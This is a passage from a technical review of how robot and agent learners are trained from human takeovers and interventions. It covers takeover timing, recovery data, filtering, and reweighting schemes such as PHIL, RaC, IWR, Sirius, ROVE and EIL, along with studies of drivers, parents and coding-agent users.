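The perfect score is less decisive than it sounds, because the human ranking comes from four people and two tasks, and another four people might have produced a different order. HIL and *RLIF*'s learning method both failed to learn in the time available with human supervisors, so the order of those two may be largely chance. Two of the other four methods were versions of Q-OIL, so an independent replication would be especially useful. Despite the perfect score, the gate does not predict individual takeovers well, with a precision of 0.175.

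The quality of the simulated corrections matters as well as their timing. When the researchers replaced the partly trained policy with one that always succeeded, methods that copy takeovers, such as HG-DAgger, became competitive. A researcher who uses a perfect expert in simulation could therefore overestimate how well copying will work with real people.

### Why the recent past might matter

The last several steps deserve attention partly because they are evidence of what the learner can do. Q-OIL's researchers point to a similar idea in psychology. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied when parents stop letting a child struggle and finish the job themselves. They watched 60 parents with children aged four or five who had to put on unfamiliar hockey gear in 11 steps. Parents took over more when the step was harder and when they rated their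 child as less capable.

In the accompanying model, a parent estimates the child's chance of success on each attempt as A/(A + B), where A and B start at values that reflect the parent's prior opinion and B goes up by one after every failure. Each attempt costs the parent c in time and frustration, and success without help is worth r more than a takeover. One more attempt is worth allowing if its expected benefit covers its cost:

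$$\frac{A}{A+B}\,r \ge c$$

Since failures only lower the estimate, a parent who decides that one more attempt isn't worthwhile has no reason to wait for later ones. The parent therefore does have a fixed threshold, c/r, but applies it to an opinion of the child built up over time.

Suppose two parents have the same threshold, c/r = 0.1. The first starts with A = 1 and B = 4, estimates the chance of success at 0.2, and takes over after six failures. The second starts with A = 2 and B = 8, which gives the same estimate but held more firmly, and takes over after 11 failures. Similarly, a long history with a robot would change when its supervisor takes over, even if the supervisor's tolerance stayed the same.

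The study is also relevant to the missing instructions in Q-OIL. Half the parents read a note describing dressing as a chance to develop skills such as problem-solving, while the other half read that it would help the child engage with the museum where the study took place. The first group took over less. Evidently, a single sentence about the purpose of a task can change when people step in, so a supervisor who knows that the robot learns from its mistakes may wait longer than one who only wants the job done.

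The comparison is limited because putting on shin guards is not dangerous and, unlike a robot operator, a parent has reasons to encourage the learner. The parents also rated their child's skill after the dressing task, so having just taken over several times may have lowered their ratings.

### Does this carry over to driving?

A supervisor has time to form an opinion of a robot that keeps missing its grasp, but not of a car that is about to hit another car. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. Their cars had assistance systems that controlled steering and speed while the driver watched the road. The drivers weren't trying to teach these systems, but their job was much like that of a supervisor who is teaching a robot.

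About 60% of the takeovers accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop for a red light or similar. Many of these had little to do with how well the car was driving, and separating them from the rest takes careful work. When the researchers relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals only 79.4% of the time.

Wang and Zhou then measured *looming* in cars closing in on the vehicle ahead. Looming is the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car that is 20 metres behind another and approaching it at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.25 per second, and will hit it in four seconds if neither changes speed. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, and used it to calculate what the looming would have been if a typical driver had been in control for the previous second. For every 0.01 per second by which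 the actual looming exceeded the calculated value, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. This figure accounts for the current looming and how fast it was changing.

So drivers may step in partly because the car is braking less than they would. However, including this comparison improved the predictions only a little, raising the score of Wang and Zhou's model from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the predictive power came from the situation at the time, including closing speed, looming and its rate of change, together with factors such as how long the car had been closing in.

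So momentary danger helps predict takeovers in driving. This is compatible with the robot results, because looming measures how dangerous the situation is, while the ratio in Q-OIL measures how much worse one action is than another. A car can be in great danger even when every available action is about equally bad.

#### Delay

Even in an emergency, people do not seem to act at one fixed level of danger. Wang and Zhou review research suggesting that drivers brake once evidence of a collision has built up, rather than after a fixed reaction time. Suppose a driver adds up looming over time and brakes when the total reaches 0.6. The driver brakes after two seconds if looming stays at 0.3 per second, and after one second if it stays at 0.6. The driver follows the same rule both times, but the recorded takeovers occur at different levels of looming, so someone reading the record could mistake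 them for takeovers by two drivers with different tolerances.

Responses to a request from the car vary even more. In one study that Wang and Zhou cite, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when the situation was not urgent. They also cite an analysis of 129 studies, in which the time available, the urgency and whatever else the driver was doing all affected the delay.

The danger often keeps growing after the takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the cars came closer to a collision, measured by time to impact, in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When the driver braked around the time of the takeover, the average time to impact was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. By contrast, the supervisor in the lane example always moved the car back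 towards safety at once. Real takeover data can therefore include states more dangerous than the one where the takeover began, along with a demonstration of how to get out of them.

#### Trust and complacency

A late takeover can mean that the supervisor was willing to accept the danger, or that they hadn't noticed it. *Complacency* is a loss of vigilance caused by the automation having worked well so far. It differs from a high threshold because a complacent supervisor would object to the danger if they saw it. Fatigue could also delay a takeover by slowing the supervisor's reactions or making them look away. Wang and Zhou's video shows the road and not the driver, so we can't tell from their data whether a driver who took over late was tired, complacent or willing to accept the danger.

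The parents' behaviour suggests how trust might affect which steps supervisors take over. When parents thought their child was not very good at dressing, they took over more often on harder steps. When they thought their child was very good at it, a step's difficulty did not predict whether they took over. If people supervising robots behave the same way, growing trust will reduce the number of takeovers and also make them a poorer guide to which parts of the task are hard.

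### How much do supervisors differ?

People can differ in their habits as well as their tolerance. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using a software agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks and ten of their own choice. The researchers measured how often people intervened, how much they did themselves, how far into the task they acted, and whether they handed control back. They then sorted the participants into four groups:

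- Hands-off supervisors let the agent work by itself, and their records contained no interventions at all.
- Hands-on supervisors intervened often, usually fairly late, and took turns with the agent.
- Collaborative supervisors intervened earlier and for short periods, and consistently handed control back.
- Takeover supervisors intervened rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

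The researchers set the number of groups at four, and with only 20 participants, the boundaries between groups may not be the same in a larger sample. But the differences between supervisors would affect any learner trained on their combined data. A hands-off supervisor contributes no corrections, so the learner can't tell what that person disliked. When a supervisor intervenes and then finishes the task, the data doesn't show how the learner would have acted after the correction. People who frequently intervene have the most influence on the dataset, even if others have better judgement.

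Participants stepped in for several reasons besides danger. Some intervened because the agent had made a mistake or was repeating the same useless action. Others realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent doing something else, such as buying the wrong brand of toothpaste. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake that they couldn't undo. These preventive takeovers could happen while the agent was still making good progress, so a progress gate would miss them.

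Guo and colleagues also trained language models to predict when people would intervene. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The best model scored 0.302, while predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.257. The progress gate in Q-OIL has an F1 of about 0.27, and predicting an intervention at every step would score about 0.15. The two tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but the best available prediction was poor in both cases.

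### What changes with experience?

The largest body of usage data concerns software, where interruptions are easy to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a program that writes and edits code. By default, users approve each action in advance, but they can also let the program act without asking and interrupt it. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran entirely without manual approval, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the program).

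Experienced users both trust the program more and interrupt it more, and Anthropic's explanation for this is plausible. A new user who checks every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the program work and steps in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users have a lower threshold for intervening, because they supervise differently. The interruption count also leaves out the refusals new users made to stop bad actions.

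Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the program's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Since the program had improved, we would expect fewer interventions even if the staff were just as strict as before.

The reasons for interrupting partly match the robot results. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came when the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone, and another 7% from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, which doesn't necessarily mean the program had done anything wrong. Claude, the model behind the program, sorted the reasons, and the researchers couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand because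 of privacy rules.

The data can't show how any one person's habits develop, either. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start than people who gave up after ten.

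## Does it matter whether takeovers come early or late?

Suppose a robot arm is about to miss the carrot it is reaching for. If the operator takes over before the gripper closes, they only have to steer it a few centimetres sideways, and the data contains an efficient grasp. If they wait until the gripper has closed on nothing, they have to open it, back away and try again. The data then includes the failed states and the recovery from them, which an early takeover would have left out. But waiting is riskier, and a learner that copies many recoveries may start making them when nothing is wrong.

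In *TimelyDAgger*'s simulated drawer-opening task, waiting to take over led to better results than taking over immediately. Two newer studies on real robots seem to disagree. One improves a robot by correcting it before it makes mistakes, and the other by deliberately recording how to recover from them.

### Correcting a plan before the robot carries it out

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested early takeovers in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, using a method called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop). PHIL works with policies that predict *action chunks*, short sequences of future actions. In this study, a chunk contained 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and the policy predicted a new one every half second.

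The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's predicted path in the air above the real table. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller. In one task, the robot had to put a carrot in a pot, and the operator stepped in when the path led to the pot before the robot had picked up the carrot. The policy keeps predicting chunks during the takeover, although the robot doesn't execute them. When the displayed path looks right again, the operator releases the trigger.

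PHIL builds preference pairs from these unused predictions. For a prediction made at step t, the rejected half of the pair, A⁻, is the predicted chunk, and the preferred half, A⁺, is the 30 actions the robot executed from step t onwards. Both halves start from the same physical state, which the robot actually reached, whereas Cai and colleagues also attach preferences to predicted states.

Suppose a takeover lasts 40 steps, or two seconds, and begins just as the policy makes a prediction. The policy makes further predictions 10, 20 and 30 steps later. The operator lets go while the last of these is on display, so PHIL treats it as accepted and leaves it out. Each of the other three predictions produces a pair. For the prediction at step 20, the preferred half of the pair runs until step 49, so its last ten actions are the policy's own.

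These rules also introduce some bias. PHIL treats the displayed plan as rejected while the operator stays in control, but the operator may simply not have let go yet. A takeover of half a second or less produces no pairs, because it contains at most one prediction, which PHIL treats as accepted.

The training objective compares how well the policy reproduces the two halves. Let ℓ(A, c) be the policy's usual imitation loss for chunk A in context c, which consists of the camera images, the robot's own position and the task instruction. A lower loss means the policy reproduces the chunk better. Then

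$$\Delta = \ell(A^-,c) - \ell(A^+,c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference, 𝓛_base is the imitation loss on the original demonstrations, and λ is the weight of the preference loss. With β = 1, a pair contributes 0.69 to the preference loss if the policy reproduces both halves equally well. It contributes 0.13 if the loss for the preferred half is lower by 2, and 2.13 if it is higher by 2.

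The preference loss depends only on the difference, so training can reduce the loss by making the policy worse at reproducing the rejected plan without making it better at reproducing the correction. The 𝓛_base term limits this by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations.

### How much of the gain comes from timing?

Jiang and colleagues used four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They trained a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, on all four. They also trained X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on every task except the banana one. Each policy started from 3 to 30 demonstrations, depending on the task and condition. The researchers then collected five episodes with early takeovers and five with late ones, and tested each trained policy 25 times.

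The table gives the average success rates across all tasks and numbers of demonstrations.

| Policy | Demonstrations only | HG-DAgger with late takeovers | PHIL with early takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 30.0% | 44.0% | 70.3% |
| X-VLA | 31.6% | 57.8% | 76.9% |

These are large improvements, but PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both takeover timing and training loss. The researchers separated the effects of the two in a further comparison, using the diffusion policy trained on the fewest demonstrations for each task. Before any takeovers, its average success rate was 16%. The next table gives the averages afterwards.

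| Training method | Late takeovers | Early takeovers | Three late episodes and two early ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference loss (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

With behaviour cloning, timing made little difference on average, though late takeovers worked better for towel folding (48% compared with 40%). With the preference loss, early takeovers worked better on all four tasks. Early takeovers therefore helped mainly when the learner could also compare the correction with the plan it replaced, so they don't explain PHIL's success on their own.

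This makes some sense, because an early pair compares the mistake the robot was about to make with what it should have done. A late pair often starts after the mistake, so the preferred half may mostly show how to recover from it.

Mixing early and late takeovers gave the best average with cloning, but with the preference loss it left the policy slightly worse than before any takeovers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value of mixing depends on the training objective, but don't explain why. Perhaps early pairs favour moving forward and late pairs favour moving back in states that look alike on camera. The drop with the preference loss could be a serious problem in practice, because real supervisors are unlikely to be consistently early or late.

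Each average in this comparison comes from 100 attempts, so the three-point difference with cloning could easily be due to chance. The 23-point difference with the preference loss is less likely to be, but a different set of five correction episodes might have changed it. Operators wore the headset only for early takeovers, so its preview may have improved their corrections as well as their timing. In the late condition, they could also step in when an error merely looked likely, so some "late" takeovers may have been fairly early.

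### Recoveries that the robot didn't need

The effect of timing was much clearer in a separate experiment on how the trained robots moved. Jiang and colleagues counted *unnecessary recoveries*, recovery-like movements made when nothing has gone wrong. They compared diffusion policies trained by HG-DAgger on late takeovers with those trained on early ones, in 12 settings that combined four tasks with three numbers of demonstrations. In each setting, they examined ten successful episodes per policy.

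The policies trained on late takeovers made 214 unnecessary recoveries in 120 episodes, or about 1.8 per episode. Those trained on early takeovers made 21, or about one every six episodes. Both groups were trained with the same method, and corrections made up similar shares of their training data (about 6–40% for late takeovers and 5–39% for early ones). With the preference loss, too, policies trained on early takeovers made fewer unnecessary recoveries in every setting.

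This is good evidence that robots copy recovery movements into situations where they don't belong. With late takeovers, the total fell from 92 in the four settings with the fewest demonstrations to 48 in the four with the most, where corrections formed a smaller part of the training data. But deciding whether a recovery was necessary takes judgement, and the paper doesn't say whether the people counting knew which policy they were watching. That knowledge could have biased their counts, though probably not enough to explain all of a tenfold difference.

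These recoveries all came from successful episodes, so their main visible drawback was the time they took. With cloning, they also seem to have done little harm overall, since late takeovers led to nearly the same average success rate as early ones.

### The case for recording recoveries

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to collect more of the movements that PHIL is designed to avoid. They divide a takeover into two kinds of movement. A *recovery* returns the robot to a state like those demonstrators pass through earlier in the task. A *correction*, in their narrower sense, moves it on to a state like those that come later. When a hanger misses a shirt collar, pulling it back is a recovery and inserting it again is a correction.

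Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large public dataset of robot demonstrations, the researchers found at least one recovery in 3.68% of episodes. They therefore required operators to begin each takeover with a recovery, continue with a correction that finished the current part of the task, and then end the episode. A display marked where the grippers had spent most time during the original demonstrations, to help operators choose where to return to.

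The learner still trained by behaviour cloning, so only the data changed. On a simulated assembly task, the data contained between one and two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without the rule about recovering first, it contained between three and ten, and recoveries became much rarer in later rounds.

On a real two-armed robot, the method hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after 5 hours of human data. Another group had earlier reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at about 89 hours. The two groups used different robots and policies, so data collection may not explain the whole difference. The learner also trained on its own successful runs, which did not count towards the human data. In a more informative comparison, on Hu and colleagues' own robot, the method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same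 performance. It also consistently beat HG-DAgger on the real tasks.

Hu and colleagues argue that recoveries help because backing away is usually easier to learn than completing the task. A hanger can be in many acceptable positions above a shirt, but it has to enter the collar in nearly the right place. A robot that learns to back away can therefore keep trying. As training progressed, the successful runs contained more recoveries and the overall success rate rose. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because later policies had more training of every kind and may have improved for other reasons. In simulation, these policies' successful runs also took longer than those of policies trained on demonstrations or by HG-DAgger.

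These recoveries did not always depend on late takeovers. Hu and colleagues asked operators to take over when failure looked imminent, then move the robot back before moving it forward. An operator can therefore take over before a serious error and still record a recovery, but only if the robot is already somewhere unfamiliar.

### Why both results can be right

How useful recoveries are depends on how often the trained robot still gets into trouble. Suppose each attempt at one part of a task succeeds with probability p, and after a failed attempt the robot gets back to a good starting position with probability r. If it can keep trying, its overall chance of completing that part is

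$$S = p + (1-p)\,r\,S = \frac{p}{1 - r(1-p)}$$

This example uses invented numbers and keeps p and r the same on every attempt. A learner with p = 0.6 completes the part 60% of the time if it can't recover, and 88% of the time if r = 0.8. For a better learner, with p = 0.95, the same r raises success only from 95% to 99%. The better learner rarely needs to recover, but unnecessary recoveries waste its time too.

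Recoveries matter more in long tasks because each part is another chance to fail. If a task has five such parts, as shirt hanging does, recoveries raise the weaker learner's success rate from 8% to 53%, and the better learner's from 77% to 95%. This may partly explain the different results, since Jiang and colleagues' tasks had only one or three stages.

Their results with different numbers of demonstrations partly fit this explanation. With the fewest demonstrations, HG-DAgger with late takeovers raised the diffusion policy's average success rate by 21 points, from 16% to 37%. The gain was 16 points with the middle number and only 5 with the most, from 46% to 51%. On the banana task with nine demonstrations, success fell from 84% to 76%.

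PHIL's gains did not decline in the same way. It gained 38 points with the fewest demonstrations and an average of about 41 with the two larger numbers, so the other policies still had plenty of room to improve. But PHIL used a different training loss, and the five correction episodes made up a smaller share of the training data when there were more demonstrations. The pattern alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that recoveries lose their value as a learner improves.

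The mixed data gives more direct support for using both early and late takeovers. Under behaviour cloning, which Hu and colleagues also used, the combination did better than either alone. A learner can benefit from examples of both avoiding an error and repairing one.

Recovery also has to be possible. A robot can usually pull a hanger out of a collar and try again, but a car can't undo a collision. When a mistake can't be undone, r in the formula is close to zero, so practising recovery adds almost nothing, and a supervisor who waits to demonstrate it takes a serious risk. The case for early takeovers is much stronger in such tasks, with near misses practised only in simulation.

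### Filtering the data around a switch

The moments around a switch of control can be poor examples whether the takeover comes early or late. People may hesitate when they take over, or move abruptly while getting used to the controls. Both PHIL and RaC reduce this problem by having the robot's arm copy the hand controller's movements from the moment of takeover, so the operator doesn't first have to match the controller's position to the arm's.

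Returning control to the learner after a takeover creates another problem, because the learner then starts the next part of the task from a state that a person helped to produce. Hu and colleagues end the episode instead, which produced better results in their simulated task as the amount of data grew. However, this approach collects no data on later parts of a task until the learner can reach them by itself.

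In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) filter out hesitant actions after recording them. They do this when training their initial policies with HG-DAgger on fleets of up to 16 robots. Each training example is a chunk of 30 actions, or one second of movement. They keep a chunk only if a person made every action in it and it begins after the first few steps of a takeover. Their largest experiment, with 96 robots, started from these policies and used no human corrections.

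A three-second takeover has 90 steps and 61 possible starting points for a chunk. If the filter removed the first 15 (an illustrative number), 46 would remain. A takeover shorter than a second would normally contribute nothing, even without this filter.

The researchers also noticed that about 5–10% of examples had an unusually high training loss, so they left the highest-loss examples out of each update. A high loss means that the learner would have done something very different from the person, which could be because the correction was clumsy or because the learner badly needed it. The researchers acknowledge that a high loss therefore doesn't prove the person's action was wrong.

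Filtering out the start of a takeover carries a similar risk. At that moment the robot is still in a state the learner reached by itself, while later states depend increasingly on the person's steering. The filter may therefore remove some of the examples most relevant to the learner when it runs alone, along with the person's hesitation.

Yu and colleagues report that this starting stage raised average success across five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0% on two robots that had not supplied training data. They did not test the filters separately, so how much the filters contributed is unknown. Filtering can't make up for a narrow set of corrections. When the takeovers came from a single robot, success at assembling a stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, possibly because the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

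In a later part of the same study, robots learned from their own successful runs, with extra training on stretches that resembled the seconds before a failure. They packed a phone successfully in 86.7% of trials when each stretch included an extra second on either side, compared with 57.5% without the extra seconds. No person took control in these runs, so the result doesn't directly test the takeover filter. But it suggests that the actions just before and after a difficult moment can be important, which is another reason to be careful about what a filter removes.

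## Can the recorded data be reweighted, or the supervisor modelled, to correct the bias?

Filtering gives each example a weight of either zero or one, and finer weights might do better. If takeovers make some states too rare in the data, training could weight those states more heavily. Another approach is to model how the supervisor decides when to step in, then use that model to interpret both the times they did and the times they didn't.

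### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* is a way to estimate an average over one distribution using data from another. Let ℓ(s) be the learner's error in state s. We want its average over d_L, the states the learner visits alone, but the data come from d_mix, the states that occur under supervision. The two are related by

$$\sum_s d_L(s)\,\ell(s) = \sum_s d_{\text{mix}}(s)\,w(s)\,\ell(s), \qquad w(s) = \frac{d_L(s)}{d_{\text{mix}}(s)}$$

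The weight is above 1 for states that supervision makes rarer and below 1 for states it makes more common. The formula works only if every state the learner will encounter without supervision also occurs under supervision (the *overlap* condition).

Reweighting can't correct for states that takeovers keep out of the data. In the lane example with takeovers at offset 2, the weight at offset 0 is 16/31 divided by 4/7, or 28/31. The weights at offsets 1 and 2 are also 28/31, so applying them doesn't change the balance of the data. At offsets 3 and 4 the weight is undefined, because those offsets have zero probability in the data. A learner that did everything right at offsets 0 to 2 and everything wrong at offsets 3 and 4 would have an estimated error of zero, but its real error would be 3/31, or about 10%.

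The takeover data alone have even less overlap, since offsets 0 and 1 are missing from them too.

A few visits to the dangerous states would satisfy the condition but wouldn't help much. If the supervisor misses one arrival in 100 at offset 2, the weights at offsets 3 and 4 are 100 times those elsewhere. But 1,000 supervised steps would include only about one step at those offsets, and the estimate for a tenth of the learner's time would depend on that one step.

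In practice, d_L is also unknown. Measuring it would mean letting the learner run alone, which the supervisor is there to prevent, and d_L changes whenever the learner does. Weighting schemes for takeovers therefore base the weights on who was in control and when, instead of trying to compute w(s).

### Giving takeovers more weight

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* introduced an early scheme of this kind in 2020, called Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). It works as follows:

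1. An operator watches the robot through a web browser and takes over by holding down a button on a smartphone, whose movements then steer the arm.
2. The system stores the takeover data and the autonomous data separately.
3. Each training batch contains equal numbers of examples from the two sets, and the learner clones the actions in both.

With N_A autonomous examples and N_T takeover examples, each takeover example effectively gets N_A/N_T times the weight of an autonomous one. In the lane example this ratio is 6, because six of every seven steps are autonomous.

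The scheme assumes that operators step in when the robot has trouble entering a *bottleneck*, a part of the task that needs a precise sequence of actions, and hand back control once the robot is through it. If they do, takeovers mark the hard parts of the task and show how to do them. The autonomous data keep the new policy close to the old one.

This has a different purpose from importance weighting. In the lane example, half the training data would come from offset 2, where the learner spends only 13% of its time when acting alone. The total variation distance between the training data and the learner's own distribution would rise from 0.10 to 0.37. That may be worthwhile if offset 2 is where the learner most needs help, but it doesn't correct the selection bias.

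The experiments used two simulated tasks, putting a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds. On the coffee task, with three operators, average success rose from 52.0% to 87.5% with IWR, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger. Collecting more full demonstrations instead, with the same amount of human control, resulted in 64.9% success.

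Some of this gain could come from better data rather than better weighting, because a better policy visits different states in the next round. The researchers checked by training every method on every method's final dataset. These are the success rates for the threading task:

| Training method | Data collected with HG-DAgger | Data collected with the unbalanced method | Data collected with IWR |
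|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover data only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| All data, unbalanced | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| All data, balanced (IWR) | 87.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

Balancing beat unbalanced training in every column, by margins ranging from about one point to 10. With one operator and three training runs per method, the smallest margin means little. The success rates are somewhat inflated for every method because each run counts only its best saved policy.

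### Discounting the moments before a takeover

IWR gives the same weight to all autonomous data, including whatever the robot did to provoke a takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, addressed this with a system called Sirius. It sorts the data into four classes and gives each class c the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where P(c) is the class's share of the recorded data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Takeovers get half of the total. The 15 steps before each takeover get nothing. Demonstrations keep their original share, whereas IWR groups them with the autonomous data and so reduces it. The remaining autonomous data make up the rest. The table shows the weights for a dataset with invented shares.

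| Class | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 steps before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other autonomous data | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Liu and colleagues derive the weight from importance sampling and use the same arithmetic. But they choose the target share for each class themselves, and they define the classes by who was in control, not by which states the learner will meet.

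Removing the steps before a takeover can still teach the learner something useful. In the lane example, a window of one step would remove every outward drift from offset 1, since each leads straight to a takeover. The only autonomous actions left there would be returns to the centre. A learner that cloned these returns would stop reaching offset 2, although nobody demonstrated what to do at offset 1.

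This depends on the window matching the supervisor's timing. If the supervisor waited until offset 4, the same window would remove only the drifts from offset 3 and leave those from offsets 1 and 2 as examples to copy. Liu and colleagues chose a window of 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react. One operator supplied all the takeovers for each task, and a slower or more tolerant operator would need a longer window.

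Liu and colleagues report that Sirius had success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots. The real-robot results come from one training run per method and 32 trials. In simulation, performance peaked when takeovers made up half of the training data, and removing the special weight from any class made the policy worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that too large a share of takeovers makes the training data less diverse.

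They also tried an existing reinforcement learning method on the same data, and it did much worse. They think it couldn't learn useful values. The operator always rescued the robot, so every recorded episode ended in success and the value function had no failures to learn from.

Researchers still use both schemes as baselines. *GAINS* (2026), which studies inconsistent takeovers, tests its method against a version of Sirius adapted to frequent updates. Other recent work replaces fixed weights with learned ones. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* initially gives every takeover example a weight of 1, but can later switch to weights based on a value function trained in the meantime.

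### When the takeovers are uneven

IWR and Sirius assume that takeovers are good examples. *ROVE* drops this assumption because a humanoid robot is hard to take over smoothly. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and has to match their pose to the robot's before starting, so the first movements are often hesitant.

ROVE divides each episode with a takeover into the robot's own attempt, an *adaptation* stage while the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a *recovery* stage that finishes the task. It then trains a value function on rewards of −1 per step, so that slower progress has a lower value. It also applies a penalty of 500 for each failed attempt and at the end of every adaptation stage.

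A simple average would undervalue states from which the data contain both good and bad continuations. ROVE therefore uses a lopsided loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V(s)\}\right|\,(\hat V - V(s))^2\right]$$

Here V̂ is the outcome estimated from the data, and the indicator 𝟏 equals 1 if that outcome is worse than the current estimate V(s) and 0 otherwise. With ROVE's setting of τ = 0.7, outcomes better than the estimate get a weight of 0.7 and worse ones get 0.3. If outcomes of −100 and −600 are equally common from the same state, their average is −350, but this loss gives an estimate of −250. The drawback of this optimism is that a lucky recovery gets the same weight as an equally good skilful one.

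The value function then scores each stretch of 16 actions by the reward collected plus the change in value. If the reward is −16 and V rises from −120 to −80, the score is −16 + 40 = 24. ROVE labels the top 30% of stretches as good and the rest as bad, trains the policy with these labels as an extra input, and steers the policy towards the good label when it runs.

Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (30 trials per policy). HG-DAgger, which copied the takeovers, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated. This strongly suggests that copying the takeovers was the problem, though only for one kind of robot.

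ROVE still depends on assumptions about the supervisor. The penalty of 500 treats each takeover as if the robot would have failed without it. At offset 2 in the lane example, that assumption would be wrong seven times out of eight. It is more reasonable for the toaster, where operators mostly waited until the robot had failed to insert the bread three to five times. The position of the penalty may matter too. In one whiteboard test, moving it from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, but with 20 trials that is a difference of only three successes.

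ROVE also adds data from outside the takeover record. The researchers filmed 180 human attempts at each task, half of which failed. The videos contain no robot actions, but a value function of states doesn't need any. They include half-finished and nearly failed states that are rare in the robot's own data, and on a held-out episode the value function trained with them tracked the robot's progress more closely. This approach is more promising than weighting when states are missing, because it supplies examples of them, but it assumes that people's failures look enough like the robot's.

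### Using the times when the supervisor did nothing

Cloning the autonomous data, as IWR does, treats the learner's own actions as examples to copy. A weaker reading is that those actions were good enough not to need stopping. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method based on this idea, called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL).

EIL learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and the learner always picks the cheapest action. (Low values are good here, unlike in the value functions above.) The supervisor is assumed to have a fixed region of acceptable states and actions, to step in as soon as the learner leaves it, and to return the learner to it. Each part of the record then puts a constraint on Q, relative to a threshold B:

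- While the supervisor lets the learner act, Q(s, a) should be at most B.
- For the last steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) should be above B.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action should cost less than any alternative in the same state.

Training turns these constraints into penalties that grow with the size of the violation:

$$\ell_B = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; Q(s,a) - B) & \text{accepted} \\ \max(0,\; B - Q(s,a)) & \text{rejected} \end{cases} \qquad \ell_C = \sum_{a'} \max(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))$$

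The total loss is ℓ_B + λℓ_C, where ℓ_C applies to the takeover data. With B = 0, an accepted action with a cost of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, while one with a cost of −0.2 adds nothing. EIL doesn't push the cost of an accepted action below B, so the learner can choose among acceptable actions.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL; Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, shows what a learner can miss if it trains on takeovers alone. Suppose a left turn always leads to a takeover and a right turn does not. A learner that always turns left and copies the rescue perfectly has no imitation error, yet it needs rescuing every time. EIL penalises the left turn itself because a takeover follows it.

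Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. EIL chose among 64 short manoeuvres and treated the 15 steps before each takeover as rejected. On a sharp right turn with a human supervisor, EIL needed 311 steps of human control before it consistently avoided collisions, while HG-DAgger needed only 223. But HG-DAgger's car weaved because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. Its final jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. Behaviour cloning still hadn't learned to avoid collisions after 1,680 steps.

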